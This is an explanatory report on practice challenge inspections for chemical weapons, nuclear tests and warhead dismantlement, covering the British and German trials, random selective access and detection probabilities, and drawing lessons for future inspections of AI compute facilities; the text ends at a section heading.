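# Practice challenge inspections for chemical weapons, nuclear tests and warheads, and their lessons for inspecting AI compute facilities

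## What is a challenge inspection, and why rehearse one?

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a site that another state suspects, whether or not the site's government has declared it. Diplomats developed the idea in the 1980s while negotiating a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. Because such inspections could reach a country's most secret buildings, several governments tested them at their own sites before signing the ban. In these practice challenge inspections, officials played inspectors and hosts. In later exercises, participants rehearsed searching for evidence of a nuclear test and dismantling a nuclear warhead. States have no comparable experience with inspecting the data centres that train large AI models, so anyone designing those inspections has to start from these exercises.

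In one British exercise, inspectors visited a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons to find out whether it also held chemical ones. Seeing every bunker would have shown them how much the station stored, so their hosts let them choose a fifth of the bunkers to enter. Some of these contained nuclear weapons, and the inspectors waited while the hosts covered the parts that the inspectors were not allowed to see. Graham Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation at the Geneva talks, argued in *Inspections on Request* (1990) that hosts who could not predict which bunkers the team would choose could not have kept chemical weapons in any of them. But a host might still have hidden some and gambled that the team would choose other bunkers.

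### Routine and challenge inspections

Most arms-control inspection is routine. A state declares its relevant sites, and inspectors visit them to check the declaration. These visits cover only declared sites, so they cannot settle a suspicion about anywhere else. The United Kingdom described this gap in *Verification and Compliance* (1984), a paper for the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the chemical weapons ban. Challenge inspections would apply to any site, declared or not. The British expected them to deter cheating, give early warning of a breach, and clear states that had been wrongly accused.

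The 1984 proposal still let a state refuse an inspection in exceptional cases, after which it had seven days to offer another way to settle the doubt. The final treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, removed that option. Under its *Article IX*, any member may request a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control, and that member must permit it. Cooper pointed out that a request could name a missile assembly plant or a military command complex, and that a government could not plausibly reply that the place did not exist. This made some delegations nervous enough to want a gentler name. In August 1990 the negotiators agreed to say "inspection on request", and papers from that period use the phrase, but the final treaty went back to "challenge inspection".

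The requesting state names the site and explains its suspicion. A team from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Chemical Weapons Convention, then inspects the site. The Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* bars nationals of the requesting state and the inspected state from the team. The host is the inspected state together with the site's staff. The requesting state may also send an observer, who watches the inspection but is not part of the team. The host can refuse the observer, but the inspectors' final report must record the refusal. Cooper listed the observer among the negotiators' worries, because a person who may well be a citizen of the accusing country will be inside a secret site.

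Inspectors report the facts and leave diplomats to judge them. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, reviews the final report and considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. Ralf Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, found the treaty rather vague about who makes the final decision on compliance. Trapp, who advised on the negotiations, recalls that some delegations wanted each state to judge compliance for itself, while others expected the Council to do it.

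Managed access is a set of rules that lets a host limit what inspectors see but still requires it to show that it complies with the treaty. If the host denies inspectors access to an area under these rules, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve their doubts in another way.

Two of the methods listed in the treaty come up often in the exercises. Shrouding means covering a sensitive object so that inspectors can see its size and location but not its details. Random selective access means letting inspectors choose a fixed share of rooms, bunkers or zones to enter, as the team at the air force station did. The treaty also lets the host clear papers off desks, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, admit only a single inspector to part of a site.

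Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, wrote in *On-site Inspections and Verification* (1999), a collection from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), that an inspection can confirm only that nothing irregular appears to be going on at one place at one time. It cannot show that a whole country keeps its promises or predict what the country will do next. Jonathan Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, thought inspectors were more likely to find a pattern of anomalies than shells full of nerve agent. Much of their work therefore consists of looking for secondary indicators, which are indirect signs of forbidden activity such as unusual safety equipment, waste treatment or energy use.

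### Chemicals, explosions and warheads

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war but let states own them. The Convention also bans their development, production and stockpiling, and obliges members to destroy what they have. The OPCW, which oversees the treaty, consists of a conference of all members, the Executive Council, and a Technical Secretariat that employs the inspectors. A pesticide plant can look much like a nerve agent plant and use some of the same ingredients, which makes the inspectors' work difficult. But chemicals leave traces, and the treaty allows inspectors to take wipes and samples of air, soil and waste water around the edge of a suspect site. Tucker reported that no member had requested a challenge inspection by August 2002,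 although the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations and Cuba had accused the United States.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). The treaty is still not in force because certain named states must ratify it first and several have not, as The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) noted in August. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2025), already uses a worldwide network of monitoring stations to detect explosions, but holds that final confirmation has to come from the ground. On-site inspections are meant to provide that confirmation by searching a defined area for evidence of a nuclear explosion.

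A chemical challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote. By contrast, a test-ban inspection needs the approval of that treaty's own Executive Council, as Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) explained. This difference has no practical effect yet, because no state can request an inspection under the test-ban treaty until it enters into force. Until then, its on-site inspections exist only as exercises, and the signatory states nominate the stand-in inspectors.

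Warheads pose a different problem, because the host admits that the object is a weapon and wants credit for dismantling it, but inspectors may not look at it. A warhead's design is one of a state's most closely guarded secrets, and showing it to inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could help that country build one. Past treaties had inspectors count missiles and launchers, but none had them follow a warhead through dismantling to confirm that it was gone. Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which has none, began working together on this problem in 2007. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) set out to devise scenarios that participants from both countries could explore without any risk of spreading weapons knowledge.

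Warhead verification depends on two tools. An information barrier is a device that measures a secret object and shows inspectors only whether it passed or failed. Chain of custody means the seals, tags, cameras and records which show that nobody swapped or altered an object between checks. If either fails, inspectors may certify the destruction of a dummy.

### Compute facilities

A compute facility is a data centre with many specialised chips that can train or run large AI models. These AI chips are built to do enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Technicians mount them in racks, tall metal cabinets that also hold the power supply, cooling and network cables. A training run can use thousands of chips for weeks or months. During the run, the chips process large amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the long list of numbers that determines how the model responds.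 Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model elsewhere.

States might one day agree to limit what kinds of AI model anyone may train, or how much computation may go into training one. Each would want to know that the others were complying, and a state that suspected a hidden or mislabelled training run would want an inspection. No treaty yet provides for this. Such an inspection would resemble a chemical one in that the equipment is lawful, the forbidden use looks much like the permitted one, and the building is full of secrets unrelated to the suspicion. But a host can log off the computers at an ammunition depot without hiding the munitions, whereas the computers at a compute facility are what the inspectors have come to examine.

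### What a rehearsal is for

In June 1989, William Waldegrave, a British foreign office minister, told the Geneva negotiators that nobody yet knew how to reconcile rigorous inspection with the protection of legitimate secrets, and that British trials were starting to produce some answers (Conference on Disarmament, *Final Record of the Five Hundred and Ninth Plenary Meeting*, 1989). Four days later, in a written answer in Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, he said the trials were meant to test the concept in practice so that negotiators could draft provisions that worked. Of the reasons to rehearse inspections, this one has the best evidence. In the first British exercises, inspectors had to argue for access to every room, and they grew more suspicious when a building they had struggled to enter turned out to be empty. The British devised random selective access as a remedy,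 and the method is now in the treaty text.

Hosts need practice too. Archie Hamilton, a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the exercises were meant to test whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting its security, above all at sensitive sites (Hansard, 1990). Much of what hosts learned was about how to behave. John Walker of the British Foreign Office, who presented the British lessons at the workshop whose proceedings Tucker edited, advised hosts not to guess when they did not know an answer. He also warned them against being too helpful, because inspectors with an eager host began to feel they were being led around.

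Walker's advice to inspectors was mostly about attention and time. The time limit on a challenge inspection runs without pause, so a team has to decide early which buildings matter, check what the host says against paperwork, and avoid letting work with instruments dominate the inspection.

Inspectors also need to try out their instruments. Those at the air force station had no portable device for examining a munition from outside. Cooper thought that with one, they could easily have shown that the weapons were not chemical. The test-ban exercises emphasised equipment far more. Xinhua reported that the organisers of the 2026 exercise in Namibia shipped about 150 tonnes of technical and support gear by sea and air.

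Finally, a government may rehearse to persuade its own sceptics. A defence ministry that expects inspectors to learn its secrets has good reason to oppose the treaty, and an exercise at one of its own sites eases that fear better than a diplomat's assurance. Walker's first lesson for hosts was that some form of access is possible in any building, however sensitive. The lesson carries weight because his government had opened its own nuclear weapons sites to practice inspectors. Reassuring sceptics can conflict with finding weak rules, because an exercise has to go well to reassure them, but a proper test of the rules should sometimes go badly. Oleg Rozhkov, who directs the on-site inspection division at the CTBTO, wanted the Namibia exercise both to demonstrate what inspectors can do and to show where they need to improve.

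### The exercises since 1988

Britain began practice challenge inspections at ammunition stores in about 1988, moved on to more sensitive sites, and had completed six by late 1990. Over the same years several countries held trial inspections on their own territory, mostly to test draft rules for routine visits to chemical plants. France ran its first practice challenge inspection in June 1990, at an army ammunition depot. Britain and Germany reported in February 1991 on two they had held jointly, and Britain reported that June on inspections at civil chemical plants, according to the document list in CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*. By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States had also held trial challenge inspections, some of them with OPCW staff taking part. The test-ban organisation held its first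 large field exercise in Kazakhstan in 2008 and its second in Jordan in 2014. Between those two, Britain and Norway rehearsed a warhead inspection in Norway in June 2009 and then ran a narrower exercise on how a host's security measures affect the inspectors, which the UK-Norway Initiative (2012) wrote up. British warhead research has continued since 2015 in larger international groups, according to the Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *The disarmament laboratory* (2019). The third test-ban exercise was due to run in Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026, and in mid-November about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were taking part, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

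## What did governments learn from trial inspections before the chemical weapons treaty?

Governments had to find out what a chemical inspection would involve before they could write workable rules for it. In Canada's *Systems study international verification organisation* (1987), analysts tried to estimate the staff and resources that a future inspectorate would need, but found this very hard without trial inspections at real plants. They left out challenge inspections because they thought the requirement for immediate and full access to a site meant there was only one way to carry them out. Governments that tried challenge inspections over the next few years found several ways to conduct them.

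In the summer of 1988, the committee negotiating the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament proposed that interested countries hold national trial inspections to test the treaty's working draft, known as the "rolling text". Delegates had agreed on the draft's structure in 1984, according to Bernauer's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990). Negotiators wanted to know whether inspectors following the draft could realistically establish that a declared chemical plant was making nothing forbidden. In September, a Swedish paper gave participants a common outline for their reports.

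Governments continued to hold trial inspections after the chairman of the consultations on the trials issued a final report, the UN's *National trial inspections* (1989), on 23 June 1989. The Conference on Disarmament (1990) listed further reports from Austria, Canada, Egypt, France, India and Yugoslavia, and New Zealand submitted one to the Conference in February 1991.

By then several governments had also begun to rehearse challenge inspections, mostly at military sites, where inspectors might have no declaration to check.

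### Checking a chemical plant through its paperwork

West Germany tested the draft treaty's rules for routine inspections on 9 February 1989 at a plant inside a large chemical complex, and the Conference on Disarmament (1989) published the government's account. The draft treaty listed warfare agents and their closest relatives in Schedule 1, and chemicals that have civilian uses but could also help to make a weapon in Schedule 2. The plant made a Schedule 2 chemical used in medicines, resins and corrosion inhibitors. It made the chemical for only a few weeks a year, in short runs between about 30 other products, and could switch to another product within a week. The plant could have produced ten times as much of the chemical as it did. Inspectors could not learn much from looking at the machinery because the process needed little specialised equipment.

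Government experts played the role of the international inspectorate. They sent the company a questionnaire and made an initial visit on 24 January. They toured the plant, agreed with the management on which tanks and pipes counted as part of it, and discussed where to take samples. They also agreed on two levels of secrecy. Inspectors could read the production and sales figures, but the papers had to stay locked up at the plant and the figures could not appear in the report. The company could withhold the reaction conditions, such as temperature, pressure, additives and duration, because inspectors did not need them to check compliance.

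Sixteen days later, five inspectors carried out the inspection in one day. They chose sampling points at random, measured the contents of one storage tank, and oversaw the analysis of the samples in three laboratories. Some tests checked whether the tanks held what the management said they held. For others, the inspectors mixed all the samples and tested the mixture for phosphorus, arsenic, sulphur, chlorine and aromatic compounds. According to the management, none of the samples contained these, so a positive result would have suggested an undeclared chemical, possibly a Schedule 1 chemical. The tests found no trace of a Schedule 1 chemical.

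Most of the assurance came from a mass balance, which compares what goes into a process with what comes out. A given amount of feedstock should yield a known amount of product, so if a plant has bought far more feedstock than its declared output needs, the rest has gone somewhere else. The inspectors checked feedstock receipts, sales lists, storage papers, weight cards and the plant's logbook. The company covered the names of suppliers and customers but left the countries of destination visible. The figures for 1988 and the first weeks of 1989 matched the declaration within the margin of error.

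West Germany concluded that a large chemical company could hardly falsify such figures on any significant scale, because so many of its other records depend on them. It did not think this held for small firms or isolated production units. The plant's flexibility also left gaps, since staff could have sent product through other pipes into other tanks. Other plants in the same complex could also have made chemicals that the treaty controlled. The government thought that tracking quantities beyond the inspected unit could give better evidence than a technical inspection of the unit alone.

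Nuclear inspectors already relied on similar accounting, but their job was easier. Greco (1991) pointed out in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* that nuclear inspectors track only plutonium, thorium and uranium, which are easier to find because they are radioactive. Chemical inspectors would have to deal with a very large number of substances and a wide range of detection equipment.

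The German plant had nothing to hide and had agreed to the day's programme in advance, so its trial showed that inspectors can check accurate records in a day, but not whether they would notice false ones. France tested that in March 1989 at a plant that made no Schedule 2 chemicals but resembled one that did. The management deliberately diverted a small amount of an intermediate, a substance made partway through the process.

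The three French inspectors caught the diversion, which a plant representative explained as an undeclared sale to meet market demand. The inspectors had studied 14 months of stock movements and had needed several years of the plant's monthly returns to check averages and look for discrepancies. They had planned to sample the products, but the laboratory was too busy to analyse the samples in time. They took air samples instead, but the results arrived only after the inspection. The inspectors must therefore have found the diversion without laboratory evidence, most likely in the records. This was a single success, the plant had designed the violation, and the team had taken part in the initial visit and some of the preparatory meetings.

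France also recorded that the inspection took two days, or seven including preparation and evaluation. The plant lost no production, but its supervisors spent the equivalent of about three months of a manager's time on the exercise. To protect its secrets, the plant gave inspectors notebooks with numbered pages and collected them every evening. A plant representative also checked any communication with the outside world. France recommended teams of four, including a specialist in accounting, and 48 hours' notice for routine inspections.

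Canada held a trial inspection at a plant that used a chemical instead of making it, a Merck Frosst pharmaceutical site in Pointe Claire, Quebec, according to a news chronology published alongside Cooper's article. The inspectors followed how the company consumed a model Schedule 2 chemical and compounded it into products, and they examined what this meant for confidential business information. A mass balance is presumably harder at such a plant, because the chemical leaves the site as an ingredient of something else.

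These trials gave negotiators some of the numbers that the Canadian analysts had lacked in 1987, and in August 1990 Canada submitted a quantitative study of the future inspectorate. But the numbers came from inspectors who already knew the plant. West Germany warned that a team arriving at short notice, without an initial visit, would need more time and perhaps more people. Challenge inspectors would normally arrive that way.

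### Six hours at an ammunition depot

In August 1989 West Germany held a practice challenge inspection at an air force ammunition depot. The site covered about 150 hectares and had about 35 ammunition stores and service buildings, plus offices, living quarters and a technical area. The Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) describes a team of five: two chemical weapons specialists, an expert in how depots are organised, and two safety experts who examined the depot's own precautions. An officer played the requesting state's observer. The depot had a few days' notice of the team's visit.

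When the inspectors arrived, their leader asked the commander to close every gate except the main one. Officials noted that in a real inspection of a large site, closing and watching the gates would take considerable time and staff. The commander then described the depot using a layout plan, and the inspectors questioned him and his staff intensively. They asked some questions in rapid succession, and officials thought the reactions could give a first sign of whether the staff were hiding something. The escort refused to answer questions about manpower and guards, saying these were irrelevant to the inspection. That may have been right in this case, but an unusually heavy guard on one bunker could be a clue, and a host that decides which questions are relevant can withhold such indirect evidence.

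The inspectors next toured the depot by bus with their escort and marked on the plan what they wanted to examine. They looked at the staff's clothing and equipment, odd features of the buildings and the treatment of liquid waste, and watched for patches of stunted vegetation. They then walked through the administrative area and made spot checks at places such as the medical station, workshops and scrapyard. This part of the visit gave them an "unexpectedly clear" idea of whether the depot held or produced chemical weapons, though officials had not expected it to matter much.

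Checking secondary indicators works because chemical weapons endanger the people who look after them. A depot that stores nerve agent would normally keep protective suits, decontamination equipment and medical supplies for treating casualties. If inspectors find none of these and the staff show no special caution, chemical weapons are probably absent. These checks also reveal few military secrets, because safety equipment and medical supplies reveal little about how a missile works.

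In the ammunition area, the team split into two escorted groups. They inspected the repair unit, the unit that handled incoming and outgoing goods, and two ammunition stores, looking at the type of bunker, the signs and any decontamination installations. They spent little time on the ammunition itself. Some of it was in containers they could not have opened without damaging the seals, but officials believed that simple sampling and the appearance of the containers and storage site would be enough to show that chemical contents were very unlikely. Experts on the team said that inspectors can usually tell a chemical munition from an explosive one with portable X-ray equipment, or even with a stethoscope that picks up liquid inside a shell. The team ended the inspection after about six hours because it was learning nothing more of significance.

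West Germany concluded that inspectors could dispel suspicion at such a depot "with sufficient certainty" and without learning sensitive information. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because the inspectors entered two ammunition stores and judged the others almost entirely by indirect signs. Those signs are most reliable when the host protects its staff. A government willing to put its soldiers at risk could keep a few sealed shells without suits or medical supplies nearby, and one with several days' warning could move revealing equipment elsewhere. The French had hidden something for inspectors to find at their chemical plant, but nobody did so in this trial, so it did not measure how often inspectors would miss cheating.

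The officials recommended that inspectors always see the administrative area and have the site's operating data, including its water and energy use. The host's briefing should be short and should not count towards the inspection time, but the inspectors' questioning should count. The team should bring support staff to seal exits and check vehicles. If inspectors still had reasonable doubts about a sensitive area, the host should have to let them in, after removing papers, switching off computers and covering classified components. The officials also wanted a separate trial of instruments and sample analysis, because they did not yet know how much time these would take.

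### Other challenge trials

Other governments tested challenge inspections at different kinds of sites. The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia reported trials at military facilities in 1990. Czechoslovakia and East Germany also held trials at chemical plants, where inspectors might look for weapons production concealed by legal work.

East Germany put the most effort into a general method. In June 1990 it submitted *Inspection methodology for challenge inspections in industrial chemical plants* together with its report on the plant trial. A third paper covered using trace analysis to detect "memory effects", residues that linger in equipment and materials after production has stopped. If inspectors can find such residues, a few days' warning helps a cheat much less, because stopping production and rinsing the pipes may not remove the evidence.

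The Dutch held trials at military air bases. In 1991 TNO-PML, a Dutch defence laboratory, prepared samples of rubber, paint and concrete to represent what inspectors might collect at a military site. It sent them to 16 laboratories in 14 countries for practice analysis. This addressed a gap in the depot trial, where inspectors had relied on what they could see and had discussed their instruments without using them.

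France was more cautious. Its *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) covers a two-day exercise at an army ammunition depot, which the chronology published with Cooper's article calls "not particularly sensitive". The French government concluded that it needed more trials. The depot was a sensible place to begin, but a trial there could not show whether managed access would protect secrets at a highly sensitive site. According to the same chronology, American and Soviet negotiators reached a preliminary agreement in August 1990 to hold two joint practice challenge inspections.

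### The dispute over refusal

While officials were rehearsing inspections, diplomats were still arguing about whether a state could refuse one. In 1984 George Bush, then the American vice president, had presented a draft treaty in Geneva that would let inspectors go anywhere at any time, with no right of refusal. Smithson recalled in *Still Rudderless* (1999) that the proposal shocked other governments. Until then states had monitored arms-control agreements from a distance, with satellites and spies, and the United States and the Soviet Union had not yet conducted even routine inspections of each other's weapons.

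The arms-control treaties that followed had weaker inspection terms. As Greco explained, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had no challenge inspections of undeclared sites. The United States had also refused, on national security grounds, to open its missile production plants to more intrusive checks. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe did include challenge inspections, but a state could refuse one if it gave all reasonable assurance that the area held no weapons covered by the treaty.

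By late 1991 the United States had doubts about its own proposal. Greco saw a growing tendency in the US administration to favour a limited right to refuse inspections, mainly because inspectors might learn military secrets. Some developing countries resisted intrusive inspections for the same reason. The practice inspections weakened this argument, because hosts had let inspectors in and still protected their secrets.

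Much of the debate was then about the perimeter, the boundary of the area that inspectors may examine. In July 1991 the United States, Australia, Britain and Japan jointly proposed that the host and the inspectors should try to agree on it. The final treaty follows this approach. If the host objects to the requested perimeter, it may propose another, but the new one must enclose the whole requested area. If the two sides still disagree, the host's version stands. A host can therefore make inspectors start from further out, which delays them, but it cannot redraw the perimeter to exclude a suspicious building. Inside the perimeter, the rules of managed access apply.

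This compromise came more from diplomacy than from the trials. The German depot had gates that the commander could close, and nobody disputed its boundary. The chemical plant raised a related problem, because inspectors had to decide how far to follow the pipes leading in and out. They settled this with the management during the initial visit, but in a challenge inspection the host might have good reason to disagree.

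Governments also had to decide what the requesting state's observer could do. After the depot trial showed that the draft treaty left this unclear, West Germany asked negotiators to define precisely how much access the observer would have and whether he could ask questions. Under the final treaty, inspectors must keep the observer informed and consider any recommendations, but the observer can enter only the parts of the site that the host allows.

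Testing a proposal did not always lead to its adoption. West Germany wanted a category between routine and challenge inspections, called ad hoc verification, and tested a format for it in 1989. The Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a trial inspection* (1989) describes the test. Pakistan objected in August 1990 that ad hoc verification would let the inspectorate start challenge inspections in disguise. The final treaty has no such category.

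### From trial to treaty text

Several rules in the treaty closely match what officials recommended after their trials. Inspectors give 48 hours' notice before a routine visit to a Schedule 2 plant, as France had suggested. The host's opening briefing may last no more than three hours, and the Germans had asked for a short one. Inspectors on a challenge inspection may monitor vehicles leaving the site. The treaty also lists the precautions that West Germany proposed for sensitive rooms. But the clearest case of a trial leading to a treaty rule is Britain's random selective access.

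A treaty rule that matches a trial's findings did not necessarily come from that trial. The draft treaty already provided for initial visits and written agreements with each plant before the Germans and French tried them out, so those trials gave negotiators confidence in rules they had already written. Shrouding also had precedents. The missile treaty required a host to show that a covered object was not a banned missile, and the conventional forces treaty let an escort deny inspectors access to shrouded objects.

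The rule that no state may refuse a challenge inspection was a political decision. The trials could not have tested it, because every host had volunteered and, in most cases, the inspectors worked for the host's own government.

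## How did Britain open secret sites to practice inspectors?

In Britain's early practice challenge inspections, the hosts resisted access too strongly. Cooper recalled that inspectors had to fight for access "inch by inch". Inspectors who have to argue their way into a building and then find it empty are likely to suspect that something was recently removed. By the end of the programme, Britain had let inspectors into a nuclear weapons store and a site that made parts for the weapons, largely because it had changed who decided which rooms to open.

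The Ministry of Defence and the Foreign Office ran six inspections at government sites over two years (Hansard, 1990). When the trials began, the British government knew of no other country doing such work, Waldegrave told Parliament (Hansard, 1989).

### Two ammunition depots

The first exercise took place in October 1988 at a conventional ammunition depot of about 20 square kilometres, with more than 200 storage buildings and a perimeter some 20 kilometres long. Four inspectors and one person playing the requesting state's observer spent two days there. According to a British paper that the Conference on Disarmament published in June 1989, the commanding officer briefed them, they toured the depot by minibus, and then they drew up a plan. They could go anywhere and pick any case of ammunition for staff to open, but four people could not have searched 200 buildings thoroughly in two days.

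In March 1989 the organisers moved to a depot a fifth of the size, with fewer than 20 storage buildings. They added a fifth inspector and increased the host team from four to eight. The hosts offered a tour and suggested an itinerary, but the inspectors put seals on all the gates before accepting the tour. The inspectors chose at random which parts of the depot to visit, took soil samples, and compared the drains and pipes with a chart. The hosts gave them only a schematic plan, to protect details of the site's layout.

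Neither depot held anything so sensitive that the hosts needed to keep inspectors out of a building, so for the second exercise the organisers invented some sensitive areas and allowed inspectors little or no access to them. This let both sides practise arguing about access, but no real secrets were at risk. Britain accepted that it needed trials at more sensitive sites before it could draw firm conclusions. Waldegrave told the Conference on Disarmament that in the meantime his officials would present the early findings with video.

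Depot staff could ship out a considerable quantity of ammunition in 48 hours, so the British suggested sending an advance party to seal the site as soon as a state requested an inspection. They also wanted inspectors to seal the transport inside the site, because a host could otherwise move hidden chemical weapons from building to building ahead of the team. Five inspectors might be too few to do all this and search a large depot.

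It was also unclear how a host could prove that a particular weapon was not chemical. Handbooks show the markings on each type of weapon, but some are classified, and a host could cheat by painting false ones. A portable X-ray machine can show liquid inside a shell, but it can miss some powders and might reveal secret details of the design. Staff could fire the weapon if they had a suitable range, or cut it open with a small explosive charge, which is dangerous. In June 1989 the British had not decided which method would be most acceptable.

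### Letting the inspectors choose

At the air force station that stored nuclear weapons, the inspectors could freely choose a fifth of the bunkers to enter, which ended the bargaining over access to each one. Because they had picked the bunkers themselves, they no longer suspected a trick when one was empty. While the hosts covered sensitive features inside the chosen bunkers, everyone going in and out was checked to make sure they removed nothing.

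The second, harder case was at a site where Britain designed, developed and produced components for nuclear weapons. The hosts divided a building they considered especially sensitive into about forty zones, some of which did not follow the internal walls. When the inspectors asked for access, the hosts refused unrestricted access but let them choose up to 20% of the zones to enter. The hosts divided some very sensitive zones into sub-zones and again let the inspectors choose a percentage of them.

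One of the inspectors was a nuclear scientist, well placed to work out what the building was for. According to Cooper, neither the scientist nor the rest of the team could determine its purpose or the quantities and types of material inside. Including a nuclear scientist was a sensible way to test the protection, but the test relied on one expert whose job was to look for chemical weapons. A foreign intelligence service could prepare its inspector better and combine what the inspector saw with other information.

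The hosts at the air force station also relied on the 20% limit to hide how much they stored. The limit could hide this only partly, because a random sample is usually a fair guide to the whole. If inspectors find weapons in half the bunkers they open, they can guess that about half of the others contain weapons too. The guess will be rough when the sample is small, and covers can hide how many weapons each bunker contains. But a host that mainly wants to hide the size of its stockpile should not count on a 20% limit.

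In July 1990, the United Kingdom gave negotiators the proposal in *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), a 25-page analysis of all six inspections.

### Covers, computers and conversation

The hosts used shrouds to cover sensitive items that remained visible in the rooms inspectors entered. In the component building, they used shrouds in every zone, but only on objects or areas they considered too small to contain anything relevant to the treaty. This size limit works well for ruling out a hidden production line, but less well for a single artillery shell, which is under a metre long. The largest permissible cover therefore depends on the smallest object that inspectors need to find.

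Hosts can also allow different levels of access to a shrouded object. The 1989 paper that the Conference on Disarmament published suggested that inspectors might only look at the covered object, or might touch it, use instruments on it, or see it with part of the cover removed. The British wanted hosts to cover as little as possible, and thought inspectors would need guidelines on how much covering to accept.

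Other precautions were simpler. Staff could put away papers and log off computers. If the site was large enough, they could also move sensitive stock to other buildings after the inspectors left, so that what the inspectors had learned about its location would soon be out of date.

Cooper thought hosts most easily overlooked the need to control conversation. A technician giving a friendly answer can reveal what a shroud is hiding. At the second ammunition depot, the hosts were open with the inspectors but limited their answers to what was relevant to chemical weapons. The inspectors felt they still got the information they needed.

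Hosts have to prepare all of this before inspectors arrive. Cooper advised national officials and local staff to work out beforehand the smallest part of each missile, aircraft or room that they had to hide. They could then start with a fairly restrictive offer and relax it in steps until they reached that limit. A host who does this at every door will return to the early exercises' arguments over each small increase in access. The steps are more useful if kept for the few places where the first offer doesn't satisfy the inspectors.

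### Does a free choice rule out hidden weapons?

Cooper wrote that the inspectors' free choice of zones "to all intents and purposes precluded" chemical weapons items in any of them. How true this is depends on how many zones a cheat would need to use.

Suppose a building has N zones, the host has hidden forbidden items in m of them, and inspectors open k zones at random. Write C(N, k) for the number of different sets of k zones that they could pick from N. The inspectors find nothing only if all their zones come from the N − m clean ones, and there are C(N − m, k) such sets. Every set is equally likely, so the chance of finding nothing is the second number divided by the first. The chance of opening at least one zone with forbidden items is therefore:

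P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

The component building had about 40 zones (N), and inspectors could open eight of them (k). If the host had used one zone, the chance of detection would have been 8 in 40, or 20%. If the host had used five, it would have escaped detection only if all five were among the 32 zones that stayed closed. The chance of that would have been 32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38 × 29/37 × 28/36, or about 31%, so the chance of detection would have been about 69%.

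| Zones with forbidden items | Chance of detection if inspectors open 8 of 40 | Chance of detection if inspectors open 16 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 36% | 65% |
| 3 | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | 69% | 94% |
| 10 | 92% | over 99% |

"Precluded" is therefore about right for a large stockpile or a production line that spreads across ten zones, but wrong for a small cache. If inspectors open a fifth of the zones, they have a one-in-five chance of finding a cache hidden in a single zone, whether the zones are bunkers, rooms or racks of computers. Dividing the building more finely would not improve that chance if they still opened a fifth of the zones and the cache still fit in one.

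Sub-zones make a small cache harder to find. Cooper did not give the percentage of sub-zones that inspectors could enter. If it was also 20%, the chance of finding something hidden in a single sub-zone would be 20% of 20%, or 4%.

The formula also holds only if nothing moves after the inspectors choose. At the air force station, the hosts worked inside the chosen bunkers while the inspectors waited outside. Checking the hosts at the door would stop them from carrying a shell out, but not from putting it under a cover. A host could also have moved weapons off the site before the inspectors arrived, and then they would not have found them even by opening every bunker.

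Inspectors must also recognise a forbidden item when they see it. At the air force station, they could not be sure they would, because the weapons were partly covered and they had no portable instrument. If inspectors recognise a hidden weapon only half the time, their chance of finding a single one falls from 20% to 10%. Cooper noted that suitable instruments became available later, including X-ray, ultrasonic and neutron devices.

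Finally, the inspectors' choice of zones has to be unpredictable. People who try to choose at random often avoid the nearest door or spread their choices evenly, and a host might exploit these habits. Drawing lots would prevent this. But inspectors who have noticed something odd about a bunker can do better than chance by choosing it, so a team might pick some zones on suspicion and draw lots for the rest.

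### Detection and deterrence

Cooper's argument that hosts could not predict the choice is more about deterrence than detection. Whether it holds depends on the chance of detection, P, and on what the host stands to gain or lose. Suppose a government gains G from successful cheating and loses L if it is exposed. If it weighs only the average outcome, it does better by cheating when (1 − P) × G is greater than P × L. With a 20% chance of detection, the loss must be more than four times the gain before the government is better off complying. With a 69% chance, the loss only has to exceed about 45% of the gain.

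A government that fears sanctions or an attack may find a 20% risk far too high, while one that expects powerful allies to protect it may accept a much greater risk. The practice inspections could not test how much risk a government would accept, because a British base commander had nothing to gain from hiding chemical weapons from his own ministry.

A host's willingness to offer inspectors a free choice of zones is some evidence of innocence, since a guilty host would have more reason to resist. But this evidence weakens once the method is in a treaty and every host is expected to use it. Inspectors then have to rely mostly on what they find. If they start with a 50% chance that the host is hiding something in one of the forty zones, they should still put the chance at 44% after finding nothing in eight. If they instead suspect a stockpile spread across five zones, the chance falls to 23%.

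These figures leave out everything else that inspectors learn at a site. The Federal Republic of Germany relied on secondary indicators as well as random checks at its air force depot. Random selective access is most convincing when combined with such indicators, especially when secrecy keeps inspectors from seeing enough of a building to judge by sampling alone.

### Inspecting an ally, and private industry

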